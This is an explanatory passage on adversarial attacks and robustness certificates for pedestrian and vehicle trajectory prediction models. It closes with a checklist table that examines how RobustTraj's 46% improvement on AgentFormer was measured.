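TrajRS offers two versions of the guarantee. The weaker one requires only the best of 20 predictions to be safe, but a planner doesn't know which of the 20 is the best. The stricter one applies to nearly all the predictions a model might make, and in the same example AgentFormer got no certificate at the 2 m threshold. Both versions compare the predictions with the recorded future, so a vehicle can't calculate them while driving.

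Both certificates limit how far the prediction moves when the input changes, whatever causes the change, but they don't guarantee that the prediction is right about a pedestrian who does something unexpected. Bahari and colleagues contrast their method with conformal prediction, which gives a region that contains the true outcome at a stated rate, as long as new data resemble the calibration data.

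Both studies cover only pedestrians. Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues applied smoothing to vehicles under attacks of up to 1 m, but they measured average errors and did not calculate certificates. On the simulated left turns, smoothing cut ADAPT's error under the 1 m attack from 2.95 to 1.43 m without making it less accurate in normal driving. The best setting for Trajectron++ lowered its error only from 2.06 to 2.02 m. A stronger attack could still produce larger errors.

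### A checklist for robustness scores

The right-hand column applies each question to RobustTraj's 46% improvement on AgentFormer.

| Question | Answer for the 46% |
|---|---|
| What does the bound limit, and in what units? | Each coordinate of each past position, by 0.5 m. A diagonal shift can reach 0.71 m. |
| Could a car drive the perturbed trajectories? | Often not. A 0.5 m zigzag at two positions per second already needs 8 m/s², about the limit of tyre grip. |
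| Which manoeuvres do the recordings contain? | Varied urban driving, with no separate results for lane changes or hard braking. |
| Is the recorded future still possible after the perturbation? | The attack doesn't ensure it, so some correct predictions may count as errors. |
| Is there a search or a certificate behind the score? | A search of 20 rounds, after which the error stopped rising. |
| What is the score without an attack? | 1.86 m with normal training and 1.91 m with RobustTraj. |
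| What is the percentage a share of? | The total error under attack, which fell from 5.09 to 2.73 m. |
| Which predictions count? | The best of five, which a planner can't identify in advance. |
| Did a planner drive in closed loop, and could other cars react? | Yes, in a separate test at 1 m with ten collision cases, but the other cars replayed their recordings. |
| Could a careful driver have avoided the collisions? | The paper doesn't report this. |
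| Did the researchers test an adversary outside the bound? | No. The second attack they tried has the same distance limit. |
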